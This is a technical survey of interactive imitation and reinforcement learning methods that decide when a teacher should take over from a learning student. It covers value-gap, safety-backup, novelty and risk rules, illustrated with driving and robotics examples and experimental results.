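They also tested AdapMen on six Atari games, with a setting that makes the controls less predictable. It did best in five of the six, and in Q*bert it was the only method that learned anything useful from the teacher. Cloning, which was the strongest of the older methods in the driving simulator, failed in most of the games.

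In the last experiment, a person took the teacher's place in the driving simulator. Every method did worse than it had with the programmed teacher. Cloning lost 75% of its performance, while AdapMen lost relatively little and finished best. HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over, did only slightly better than cloning. This was despite the person trying hard to correct the student, and despite HG-DAgger training on more of the person's actions than AdapMen did. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are unreliable judges of when to step in and that an objective rule is important.

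The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The human expert may have been poor at this particular job, and a driving simulator gives a person less warning of trouble than a real car does. AdapMen also needs a value estimate or a stand-in for one, whereas HG-DAgger needs only the person. The result still shows that human gating can fail even when the human is willing and can drive.

### Taking over only for safety

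Sometimes the teacher can keep the student safe but can't do the task itself. A program that brakes whenever anything looks wrong won't win a race, but it might be the only teacher a student needs while learning to race. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) applies the value-gap idea to this kind of teacher, called a backup policy.

In place of reward, their rule counts danger. Let D(s, a) be the probability of an accident if the car takes action a now and the backup policy drives afterwards, with an accident t steps ahead counted as γᵗ. The backup takes over when

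D(s, a_S) − D(s, a_B) > η

where a_B is the backup's own action and η is the threshold. This difference is the advantage of the student's action, measured in danger.

The advantage rule leaves the student in control when taking over would barely reduce the danger. Suppose the car is sliding on ice, with a 60% chance of an accident if the backup brakes and 61% if the student steers. With η = 0.05, the student keeps control and learns something about ice. A simpler rule that takes over whenever D(s, a_S) exceeds 20% would give the backup control for the whole slide and gain almost nothing.

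The resulting guarantee has the same form as the one for lost reward. During training, the probability of an accident is at most the backup's own, measured from the start of the drive, plus η/(1−γ) and an allowance for errors in D. With η = 0, the shared drives are as safe as the backup's. If the threshold η is above zero, it has to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful. At γ = 0.99, η = 0.0001 adds one percentage point to the bound, while η = 0.01 adds a hundred and guarantees nothing. EGPO's guarantee assumes a teacher that is nearly safe in every state, whereas the backup only has to be safe from the start of the drive, which is much easier to arrange.

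The student is trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on data in which the drive ends at the moment of takeover with a penalty of 1. It doesn't imitate the backup, because it would only learn to brake. If the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for this altered task, the student is almost as safe as the backup, even after the backup is removed.

The student may earn less reward because it can't learn a route that the backup always interrupts. Wagener and colleagues bound this loss by 2/(1−γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger a takeover. If that probability is 1% and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the student may lose up to 2 points out of a possible 100.

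The takeover rule must also leave the student at least one action in every state that doesn't trigger a takeover. Otherwise the student can reach states where it gets the penalty whatever it does, and it may still go there for the reward along the way. The advantage rule meets this condition when η is zero or more and the student can choose any action the backup would, because the least dangerous action never triggers a takeover.

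An experiment with a simulated running robot shows why this matters. The robot earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. Wagener and colleagues compared a simple rule, which predicted the height one step ahead, with advantage rules that planned several steps ahead. The simple rule prevented every violation during training, but the student trained with it was consistently unsafe when running alone. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably broke the condition by stepping in when the student had no action left that would have avoided a takeover. The students trained with the planning rules stayed safe on their own.

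All versions had far fewer violations during training than methods that build the safety limit into the learning algorithm, and they ran about as fast as one of the standard ones. To make takeovers come earlier, Wagener and colleagues used a cost that rises as the robot approaches the limit, so the results don't test the pure form of the rule, which only counts accidents.

### Learning the teacher's values instead of its actions

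If only lost value matters, a student shouldn't have to copy all of the teacher's habits. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a learning algorithm called OVI in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* The teacher never takes over in OVI and only supplies labels, as in DAgger.

OVI starts from the same lemma but compares the teacher with the student driving alone. The student's shortfall is the sum of its value gaps on the states it visits. It can therefore match the teacher's return by choosing actions that are equally good under the teacher's Q-values, even if the teacher would never choose them. Suppose a teacher overtakes on the left when the car ahead is red and on the right when it is blue, though both sides are equally good. A student would have to recognise colours to copy this teacher, but it can match the teacher's return just by knowing that it can overtake on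 either side.

The teacher's Q-values are unknown, and the student sees no reward, so OVI uses a set of candidate Q-functions that includes the true one. It repeatedly picks the candidate under which the student's actions score worst compared with the teacher's labels, and shifts the student towards actions that score highly under that candidate. If the student is not much worse than the teacher under any candidate, it is not much worse under the true Q-function. The algorithm settles the student's behaviour at step 1 before moving on to step 2, and so on, so that the states at each step stay fixed while the student learns what to do there.

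Viano and colleagues prove that this can't work from recordings alone. Even in a two-step task with only two candidate Q-functions, the number of recorded drives a student needs can grow with the number of states. The overtaking example suggests why. If the teacher always passes on the left and both sides are equally good, a student that has learned only the values will pass on the right half the time. It then reaches places the recordings don't cover. With interaction, the teacher can label those places too.

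In the experiments, the teachers were neural networks with two layers of 64 units each, and the students had between 2 and 64 units per layer. When the students were as large as the teachers, cloning and DAgger did well on all four simulated control tasks. Both got worse as the students shrank, while OVI still did well with 2 units per layer. In a separate artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI reached the teacher's return much faster than DAgger, although its drives never resembled the teacher's.

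These results support judging a student by value, and they suggest that doing so matters most when the student is much smaller than its teacher. They don't show that a value-gap rule would pick good times to take over, because OVI's student always keeps control. The number of labels required by OVI's guarantee also grows with the fifth power of the horizon, much faster than for DAgger, so a student large enough to copy its teacher may still need fewer labels if it learns by copying.

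## When the teacher is imperfect too

A good teacher can be hard to find, so in 2023 Xue and colleagues designed TS2C, their method based on the value gap, to work with mediocre teachers as well. In their main example, a car comes up behind a slower one. The teacher would stay behind, while the student would overtake, which is faster and, in this case, safe. A rule based on the action difference gives the teacher control as soon as the student starts to pull out, so the student never completes an overtake, however long training lasts.

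### How tightly the teacher limits the student

Xue and colleagues turn this limit into a theorem about the log-probability test, where ε is the threshold below which the teacher takes over. According to the theorem, the return of the mixed policy stays within a certain distance of the teacher's:

|J(mixed) − J(teacher)| ≤ √2 · (1−β) · R_max · √(H−ε) / (1−γ)²

Here R_max is the largest reward for one step, β is the weighted intervention rate, and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, which measures how random its actions are. The published statement has J(teacher) where J(mixed) should be, but the proof has the right term.

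The upper half of the bound, which is supposed to show that a weak teacher limits the mixed policy's return, rules out almost nothing in practice. At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 14,142 · (1−β) · √(H−ε) · R_max, while no policy's return can exceed 100 · R_max.

The formula also contains two mistakes. The entropy has the wrong sign, so the term under the root should be −H−ε, and, as in the value-gap bound, 1−β should be the student's plain share of the steps. Even with both corrected, the cap is too loose to be useful. Suppose a game has a few buttons, and the teacher always presses the same one in a given state, so H = 0. The student keeps control as long as it gives the teacher's button a probability of at least 90%, so ε = ln 0.9, or about −0.105. If the student plays 95% of the steps, the cap on the mixed policy's advantage over the teacher is more than 40 times the largest possible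 return. If the teacher earns half of the maximum, the cap only starts to matter when the required probability reaches about 99.999%.

The overtaking example is therefore a better argument than the theorem. Overtaking requires several consecutive steps that the teacher wouldn't take, and the rule interrupts the first. The student can still improve on the teacher through differences too small to trigger a takeover.

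EGPO's probability test is even stricter when the teacher's actions vary little. EGPO did very badly with a teacher trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the teacher being less random than one trained with PPO, another standard algorithm.

### How TS2C works

The bound for the value-gap rule has only a lower side, so nothing in it stops the student from doing much better than the teacher. TS2C turns the rule into a working algorithm:

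1. The teacher drives for 50,000 warm-up steps with random noise in its actions, so that the car also visits states the teacher would normally avoid.
2. Ten neural networks learn the teacher's Q-values from these drives. They have the same structure but different starting weights.
3. The student then starts to drive. At each step, the teacher takes over if the value gap, averaged over the ten networks, exceeds 1.2. It also takes over if the variance of their estimates for the student's action exceeds 2.5, which suggests that the car has entered unfamiliar territory.
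4. The student learns by reinforcement learning from every step, whoever was driving. The algorithm subtracts 1 from the reward on the step before each takeover, so the student learns to avoid needing one.

As a side effect, the noise makes the networks learn the Q-values of the noisy driver, who is probably worse than the real teacher at getting out of difficult situations.

The same rule can also limit accidents if each one reduces the reward by η points. The expected number of accidents is then at most the teacher's, plus an allowance for the threshold, plus (J(mixed) − J(teacher))/η. The last term grows as the student improves on the teacher. With η = 10, a mixed policy that earns 20 points more than the teacher may have two more accidents per drive without breaking the guarantee.

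Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in the MetaDrive simulator, with 100 scenes for training, 50 new ones for testing and four random seeds. The strong, medium and weak teachers were versions of a policy saved at different stages of its training. TS2C converged within 200,000 steps with all three, and its students outperformed the imperfect teachers. EGPO and importance advising did much worse with the medium and weak teachers, and their cars crashed or left the road more often during training. With the medium teacher, TS2C beat reinforcement learning without a teacher on both reward and safety.

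EGPO and TS2C differ in more than their takeover rules, but Xue and colleagues also tested the rule on its own. When they gave TS2C an action-based rule and changed nothing else, it performed poorly. The penalty and the ensemble of networks also mattered, while the variance threshold made little difference.

On three simulated control tasks, EGPO, which uses the action-based rule, was best at balancing a pendulum but struggled with a hopping robot and a walking one. TS2C beat soft actor-critic without a teacher on all three. Xue and colleagues point out that the pendulum has only one control and that the teacher's action was already close to the best one.

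TS2C can use a weak teacher because the student learns from the reward what the teacher gets wrong, so it doesn't suit tasks without a reward.

### Who drives after the next step?

TS2C still depends on the teacher's ability. Its Q-values estimate the return if the teacher drives from the next step on, so a good plan that only the student can finish gets a low value.

Suppose there is only one gap in the oncoming traffic, so a car that doesn't pull out now will follow the slow one to the end. Following is worth 6. If the student pulls out and the teacher then takes over, the teacher loses its nerve, brakes and drops back, and the manoeuvre is worth 4. If the student finishes the overtake, it is worth 9. The first two rows of this table show these values, and the other two describe a sharp bend that the student hasn't learned to drive:

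| Action now | Value if the teacher drives afterwards | Value if the student drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the slow car (teacher) | 6 | 6 |
| Pull out (student) | 4 | 9 |
| Steer round the bend (teacher) | 50 | 2 |
| Go straight on (student) | 1 | 1 |

With the teacher's Q-values, the gap for pulling out is 6 − 4 = 2. That exceeds TS2C's threshold of 1.2, so the teacher takes over and the car stays behind the slow one, as it would under an action-difference rule. In the simulator, however, Xue and colleagues saw a TS2C student overtake where an action-based rule kept the car behind, so presumably their teacher could have completed that overtake reasonably well. A threshold above 2 would let the student overtake here, but it would also allow any real mistake that loses 2 points.

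If the student completes the overtake, it earns 3 points more than the teacher would. By the performance-difference lemma, this difference is the sum of a 2-point loss on the first step and a 5-point gain on later steps, both measured by the teacher's Q-values. The takeover rule depends only on the first step, so the teacher intervenes there and prevents the gain.

An alternative is to assume that the student drives afterwards. The student then keeps control when it pulls out, because 9 is more than 6. But at the bend, the student crashes soon after the teacher steers correctly for one step, so the correction is worth only 2. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the teacher doesn't take over, although it could have saved the car by driving the whole bend. This kind of rule therefore gives weak students the least help.

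When the teacher will supply only one step, it makes more sense to assume that the student continues. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measure a teacher's help this way on maths problems, with a small language model as the student and a larger one as the teacher. At some point in the student's solution, they replace its next reasoning step with one from the teacher and let the student finish 128 times. They compare the share of correct answers with the share the student gets when it continues from the same point without that step. They score the student's original step in the same way.

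In solutions that had failed, the teacher's step raised the chance of a correct answer by 6.4 percentage points on average, while the student's original step had lowered it by 2.1. In solutions that had succeeded, the teacher's step added only 0.7 points and the student's added 3.2. Some of this contrast arises because a solution that ended well is more likely to contain lucky steps. The teacher's steps don't have that bias, and they still helped far more in the failed solutions, where there was more to repair.

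About a quarter of the teacher's steps in failed solutions made no measurable difference. Some of them may have been good steps that the student couldn't follow up. Predicting which steps will help is also hard without running all the continuations. None of the easily computed signals that He and Li took from the student's own step had a correlation above 0.08 with the benefit of replacing it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test called FTB that compares student continuations before accepting a takeover, but the computation this requires is a drawback.

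### Letting the better driver continue

The Q-value gives the right answer in both examples if it assumes that the better of the student and the teacher drives at each later step. Pulling out is then worth 9 because the student will finish the overtake, and steering round the bend is worth 50 because the teacher will keep steering.

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called IBRL on this assumption. Its teacher is a network trained on human demonstrations. At each step, the student and the teacher propose actions a_S and a_T, and the robot executes the one with the higher Q-value. The Q-values themselves come from the update

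Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max{Q(s′, a′_T), Q(s′, a′_S)}

where s′ is the next state and a′_T and a′_S are the two proposals there. In a real-world task that involved hanging up a cloth, IBRL did 2.4 times as well as the next best reinforcement-learning method. The other methods couldn't even beat the cloned teacher after two hours of training.

IBRL can get stuck, however, if its first estimate of the value of the student's action is too low. Suppose it values pulling out at 5. Following is worth 6, so the car never pulls out, and the estimate never improves. Hu and colleagues solve this by choosing between the two proposals at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ). Here β isn't the intervention rate but controls how strongly the choice favours the higher value. At β = 1, the car would pull out about 27% of the time and soon learn that overtaking is worth 9. This version worked better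 when the robot received exact positions as input, but it wasn't necessary with camera images, possibly because an update for one image also changes the estimates for similar ones.

*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends IBRL to teams of robots. It points out that the student never trains to copy the teacher, because the teacher only proposes actions, which the Q-function accepts or rejects. A bad teacher therefore wastes some time at first but doesn't teach the student bad habits.

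IBRL's Q-values estimate how well the student and teacher drive together, and the two still share control after training. If the teacher always handles a particular bend, the student has little reason to learn it. TS2C's student also learns from Q-values that assume shared control will continue, but the penalty for takeovers encourages it to drive alone.

*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) presents RPI, a method that compares whole policies instead of single actions. In each state, RPI estimates how much the teacher and the student would each earn by driving to the end. The student learns from the teacher only where the teacher would earn more. In the example, the student would rely on itself behind the slow car, where it can earn 9 against the teacher's 6, and on the teacher at the bend.

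To estimate these values, RPI lets the student drive up to a random step and then has its selected policy finish the drive. This tests how well a teacher handles situations the student created, whereas TS2C's warm-up covers only the teacher's own driving and whatever the noise adds. However, the estimates assume that one policy drives to the end. Liu and colleagues call this "not ideal" and add a search for the best next action. This one-step search still misses some plans in which the student drives for a while and the teacher then finishes.

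### A poor driver who is a good judge

A teacher can judge the student with a different policy from the one it acts with. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. Their simulated teacher acts with one policy, which can be very bad, and uses the Q-values of another, which can be much better, to decide when to take over. It usually takes over when the Q-value of its own action exceeds that of the student's action by more than a threshold.

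The student sees no task reward. It receives −1 for the step before each takeover and 0 for every other step, and it learns by reinforcement learning to avoid takeovers. HG-DAgger, by contrast, copies the teacher's corrections. These were the average scores with the weakest teachers, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Task | Teacher's own level | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
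|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking robot | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping robot | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The students did far better than the teachers who corrected them, mostly because the takeovers came at informative moments. When Luo and colleagues replaced the judge's Q-values with worse ones, the students got worse too. So RLIF needs a good judge rather than a good driver, and the simulation assumed one was available. A person may well be a better judge than driver, but it is hard to know by how much.

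### How good are human corrections?

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how good human corrections are. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The study scored every correction with the Q-values of a policy that had already mastered the task. On average, the humans' corrections implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as that policy's own actions. Ordinary human demonstrations implied 1.91 times as many, so people did worse when correcting a robot than when doing the whole task themselves. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

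These scores may be too harsh, for the same reason that the teacher's Q-values undervalue an overtake. They are calculated as if the reference policy acts next. A sensible correction can get a bad score if the person is preparing to grasp an object from the left and the reference policy has only mastered grasping it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that different ways of doing the task explain much of the gap between the humans' corrections and what the trained robots did.

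The paper's method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a suggestion. It adds a small bonus to the value of actions taken during a takeover, which makes the student more likely to try them. A second Q-function estimates what happens afterwards without the bonus, so that the bonus doesn't spread back to earlier steps and reward the student for getting into trouble. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence and the student's behavior depends on the task reward.

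Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods. Q-OIL did best, HG-DAgger made some progress, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never succeeded. The human also had control for less of the training time with Q-OIL, 18% compared with 25%.

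Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use the consistency of the human's actions as a clue to their quality. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the student close to the human in states where the human acts consistently, and lets it follow its own Q-values where the human's actions vary. The allowed difference between the student's action and the human's average action is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the human's actions in that state.

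In one of Zhao and colleagues' eight tasks, a robot had to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which the human operators found slow and awkward. SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger's fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated. SiLRI's robot also became faster than the operators at inserting a USB plug and closing a bin. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block, Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one. SiLRI averaged about 74% across the two and HG-DAgger 63%, with HG-DAgger's results varying much more. But each method had only one training run per operator.

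But a consistent teacher is not always a good one. The teacher that always stays behind the slow car is consistent, so SiLRI would hold the student close to it and discourage overtaking. Comparing values directly avoids this problem if the Q-function is good enough. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) trains the student towards a stored action, such as a human correction, only when the Q-function gives it a higher value than the student's own action. It doesn't blend the two, because a blend would keep pulling the student towards old corrections after it had learned better actions.

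### When the student moves ahead

A student can surpass its teacher even while learning to imitate it. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a language model acts and a teacher model scores each token of its output but never takes over. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, two students at their peak solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16.0% and 4.7% of them. The students also solved more than 93% of the tasks that their teachers usually solved.

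This happens because training fixes the student's mistakes faster than it damages what the student already does well. In one task that required heating an apple, the student's probability of going to the microwave rose from almost zero to 87%. Its probability of choosing the correct action "heat apple" fell from 82% to 58%, because the teacher gave that action only 7.6%, but 58% was still enough to complete the task. This advantage comes early in training, so an imperfect teacher may do more harm the longer the student imitates it.

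Takeovers also tend to help while the student is behind. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and tasks, with teacher models taking over from states that untrained students had reached. In 11 combinations, the teachers succeeded more often than the students had. The exception involved a relatively strong student in ALFWorld.

*DTDD* (2026) compares on-policy distillation with and without takeovers in 23 experiments. In 19 of them, the results fitted a pattern in which takeovers helped most when distillation alone left the student well below its teacher. In a rebuilt version of WebShop, a simulated online store, the teacher was worse than the student trained without takeovers, so takeovers steered training towards a worse policy. The formula in *UOPD* holds for any teacher, including this one.

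A large gap between teacher and student doesn't guarantee that takeovers will work. One very small student in ALFWorld was far behind its teacher but couldn't reliably learn the recoveries the teacher demonstrated. In a coding task, too many takeovers left the student with too little experience of its own.

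## Taking over when the student is uncertain or at risk

Most of the rules so far compare the student with the teacher, so they need the teacher's action or Q-values, or a prediction of either. A student can also detect trouble from its own calculations, by checking whether the current state resembles its training data or by estimating how often it succeeds from similar states. The teacher then has nothing to do until one of these checks triggers a takeover.

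### Asking for help when confidence is low

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, present an early method of this kind, which dates from 2009. The student is a classifier that picks one of a few actions and gives a confidence score for its choice. It acts alone only if the current state passes two tests:

- The distance to the most similar demonstrated state is less than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.
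- The confidence score is above a threshold, which is the average score the classifier gave to its own mistakes on held-out examples.

If a state fails either the distance test or the confidence test, the student pauses and waits for the teacher to choose the action. The distance test detects unfamiliar states, and the confidence test detects ambiguous ones, where the teacher has shown different actions in states that look alike. The distance test is needed because a classifier can be very confident where it has no data. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring.

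A student can pass both tests and still be wrong, so the teacher can also correct mistakes after they happen. Chernova and Veloso tried the parts separately and together in a simulator, where a car had to weave through slower traffic by changing lanes:

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time spent in collisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Student, with one confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
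| Student, with several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Student's requests and teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The student chose useful demonstrations, but it stopped asking for them while it was still clipping other cars. Corrections fixed this, but they required a person to watch the whole time. Corrections alone led to 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when the student could also ask for help. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, and the simulator paused at each request, whereas traffic on a real motorway would keep moving.

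### What disagreement in an ensemble can mean

A policy that outputs a steering angle usually has no confidence score. The common substitute is the variance of the actions that an ensemble of networks proposes, much as TS2C uses the variance of its Q-value estimates. In this made-up example, five networks steer a car on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right):

| Situation | Outputs of the five networks | Mean | Variance | Teacher |
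|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel verge, absent from the data | −0.50, −0.20, 0.00, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.123 | −0.30 |
| Obstacle with room on both sides | −0.40, −0.40, −0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.154 | −0.40 or 0.40 |
| Bend that is tighter than it looks | 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00004 | 0.50 |

The networks' outputs differ on the gravel because they have too little training data from it. A few demonstrations there would bring the outputs closer together, so this is the kind of uncertainty that a takeover can remove.

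At the obstacle, every network outputs a good action, and the outputs differ only because passing on either side works. More demonstrations won't resolve the disagreement if the teacher keeps using both sides. Chernova and Veloso describe the same problem for their classifier, which would request help at such an obstacle indefinitely. Averaging the five outputs is worse than using any one of them, because the average steers into the obstacle.

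At the bend, the networks agree but are all wrong, because they learned from the same recordings, in which every bend that looked like this one was gentler. Variance can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Comparing them with the teacher would reveal it, because the squared difference of 0.04 is sixteen times SafeDAgger's threshold.

The variance also depends on the type of network. The obstacle example assumes that each network steers to one side. A network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of the demonstrated actions, so all five might steer almost straight ahead, between the two valid actions. The variance would then be close to zero even though the action is wrong.

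### Requiring both confidence and agreement

In 2017, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, estimated a student's confidence with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network to produce a range of actions. Their next method, *EnsembleDAgger* from 2018, uses an ensemble instead. The student keeps control only if

‖ā_S − a_T‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where ā_S is the mean of the ensemble's actions, σ² is their variance, and τ and χ are thresholds. With τ = 0.0025 and χ = 0.01, the teacher would take over in all three situations in the table. The variance test is enough at the obstacle, and the action test is the only one that works at the bend. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses this rule as its baseline, with the standard deviation in place of the variance.

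The reasoning is that good teachers keep away from danger, so a state unlike any in their demonstrations is more likely to be dangerous. The student should therefore have less freedom to differ from the teacher in unfamiliar states. Ideally the limit on the action difference would shrink gradually as the variance grew, but two fixed thresholds are easier to set.

An experiment with a simulated pendulum compared the two tests by letting the student act in the same fraction of states under each. The variance test kept the student close to states that the teacher had labelled. The action test also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states, where its output matched the teacher's by chance. The student trained with the variance test learned to balance the pendulum from a much wider range of starting positions.

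The variance test also produced a better student on a simulated running robot for the same loss of performance during training. Using both tests made the shared runs safer, but it improved the student in only one of the five settings, and only slightly. The advantage doesn't carry over to every task, since EnsembleDAgger did poorly against AdapMen.

The combined rule needs the teacher's action even when the student is confident. Only the variance test avoids this, but used alone it allows any error in a familiar state. *EnsembleDAgger* acknowledges that familiar states aren't always safe, because some tasks force the teacher to pass close to danger repeatedly.

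### ThriftyDAgger: novelty and risk

Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger in 2021 to deal with such bottlenecks. It keeps the ensemble's variance as a measure of novelty and adds an estimate of the student's chance of completing the task. Let

Q_G(s, a) = E[γᵏ]

where k is the number of steps until the student reaches the goal, and a failed attempt counts as 0. The student takes action a in state s and then drives the rest of the way itself. The risk is 1 − Q_G(s, a). If the student succeeds 80% of the time from some state, always in 100 steps, and γ is 0.9999, then Q_G is about 0.79 and the risk is 0.21.

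A neural network learns Q_G from recorded steps. Its training target is 1 at the goal and, elsewhere, γ times its own estimate for the next state and the action the student would take there. The only feedback it needs is whether the robot has reached the goal.

While the student is in control, the teacher takes over when

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a_S) > β.

The novelty and risk thresholds for takeovers come from quantiles of past scores. The student gets control back when its action is close to the teacher's and its risk has fallen below a stricter limit than the one for takeovers.

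The risk network also needs attempts in which the student acts alone, so that it can learn to recognize failure. Hoque and colleagues ran ten of these after every 2,000 steps of training in simulation. These failures are harmless when a simulated robot drops a ring, but a car would need a safer source of them.

The risk estimate also doesn't compare the student with the teacher, so on the icy road described earlier it would trigger a takeover that barely helps.

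### How ThriftyDAgger performed

In the main simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps with a human teacher at a keyboard. The last column gives the student's successes in 100 attempts without help:

| Method | Takeovers | Steps by the human | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
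| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best student, but the human controlled the robot for 42% of the steps, compared with 17% for HG-DAgger. Some of its advantage must come from having 2.4 times as many corrections to learn from. The versions with only one signal also collected much less data than the full method, so their lower scores don't prove that both signals are necessary.

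ThriftyDAgger takes less of the human's time than HG-DAgger only if each takeover adds more than 61 steps. If each takeover adds L extra steps of the human's time, the totals are 84L + 4,153 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 124L + 1,705 for HG-DAgger. These totals leave out the time that a person using HG-DAgger spends watching the robot.

In a harder block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger's student succeeded 52 times in 100 and HG-DAgger's 56 times, although the human again supplied more steps to ThriftyDAgger's. The version with novelty alone succeeded 31 times and the version with risk alone only 8, even though the risk version received more than twice as many human steps. On a physical surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's student succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better. The cloned student,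 which had only the initial demonstrations, never succeeded.

The user study provides better evidence for the timing of the takeovers. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the automatic rules, they played a card-matching game until a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and didn't play. These are the averages per person:

| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
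|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent controlling robots | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

In this small study, robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method. ThriftyDAgger also took less human effort, so extra help can't explain the result. Participants found ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger less frustrating than the other two methods. Watching three robots at once was hard, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting the card game with requests from very similar states.

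### Where novelty and risk fail

A novelty test misses danger in states the student has seen often. Every demonstration of the ring task includes the moment when the ring meets the cylinder, so the ensemble has plenty of data there and its members make similar predictions. The student may still wedge the ring against the side half the time. In that case the variance is low but the risk is about 0.5, so only the risk test triggers a takeover.

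The risk estimate can't be trusted in unfamiliar places, because the risk network has learned from the same limited set of states. On a snow-covered road, it might put the risk at 5% because the snow resembles pale concrete. If the ensemble's outputs vary widely on the snow, the novelty test triggers the takeover instead. In ThriftyDAgger, the risk estimate therefore matters only in states that the novelty test classifies as familiar.

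Novelty and risk also produce different false alarms. A car park with unusual markings may be novel even though any reasonable steering is safe there. Risk can stay high when the teacher has no better action to offer.

Both signals can miss the deceptive bend from the ensemble example. But the risk estimate can be corrected after the student makes a confident error. If one in ten similar-looking bends is too tight and the student crashes there, the risk estimate for all of them should rise to about 10%, while the variance stays low because the networks still agree.

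ThriftyDAgger's results fit this account reasonably well. On the ring task, trained students that could still call for human help completed 20 of 20 attempts with both signals, 18 with novelty alone and 12 with risk alone. The students' training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signals. Tang and Zhi also combine two checks, one of visual similarity and one of the proposed motion, because the same view can call for different actions at different stages of a task.

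### Replacing the ensemble

An ensemble multiplies the cost of training, and its variance mixes missing data with a choice between good actions. Random network distillation measures novelty from the state alone. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, use it in a method called RND-DAgger, which works like this:

1. A network with random weights assigns meaningless numbers to every state. Its weights never change.
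2. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the states in the training data.
3. While the student acts, the squared difference between the two outputs measures novelty. The teacher takes over when it exceeds a threshold.
4. The student gets control back after the difference has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps.

Suppose the random network outputs 0.62 for a state on the road and 0.20 for one on gravel. The second network was trained on the road and outputs 0.61 there, so the squared difference is 0.0001. On gravel it might output 0.58, which makes the squared difference 0.144. The obstacle that can be passed safely on either side doesn't cause a problem, because the method doesn't use actions.

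Biré and colleagues compared the methods on a racing game, a running robot and a maze, using programs as teachers. In the maze, RND-DAgger's student reached its goal 72% of the time, compared with 63% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for LazyDAgger. In the other two tasks, it performed about as well as EnsembleDAgger. It needed far fewer takeovers in the racing game, 368 compared with 2,785, though part of that reduction probably comes from the minimum length of each takeover.

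With a human teacher in the racing game, RND-DAgger trained a student about as good as HG-DAgger's from a similar number of demonstrations, and it took less of the teacher's time because the game could run faster whenever the student was driving. But the teacher has to take control immediately when signaled, which may be impossible in a real car. Random, irrelevant changes in a camera image can also look novel forever, and a novelty measure can't detect a dangerous bottleneck that the student has seen many times.

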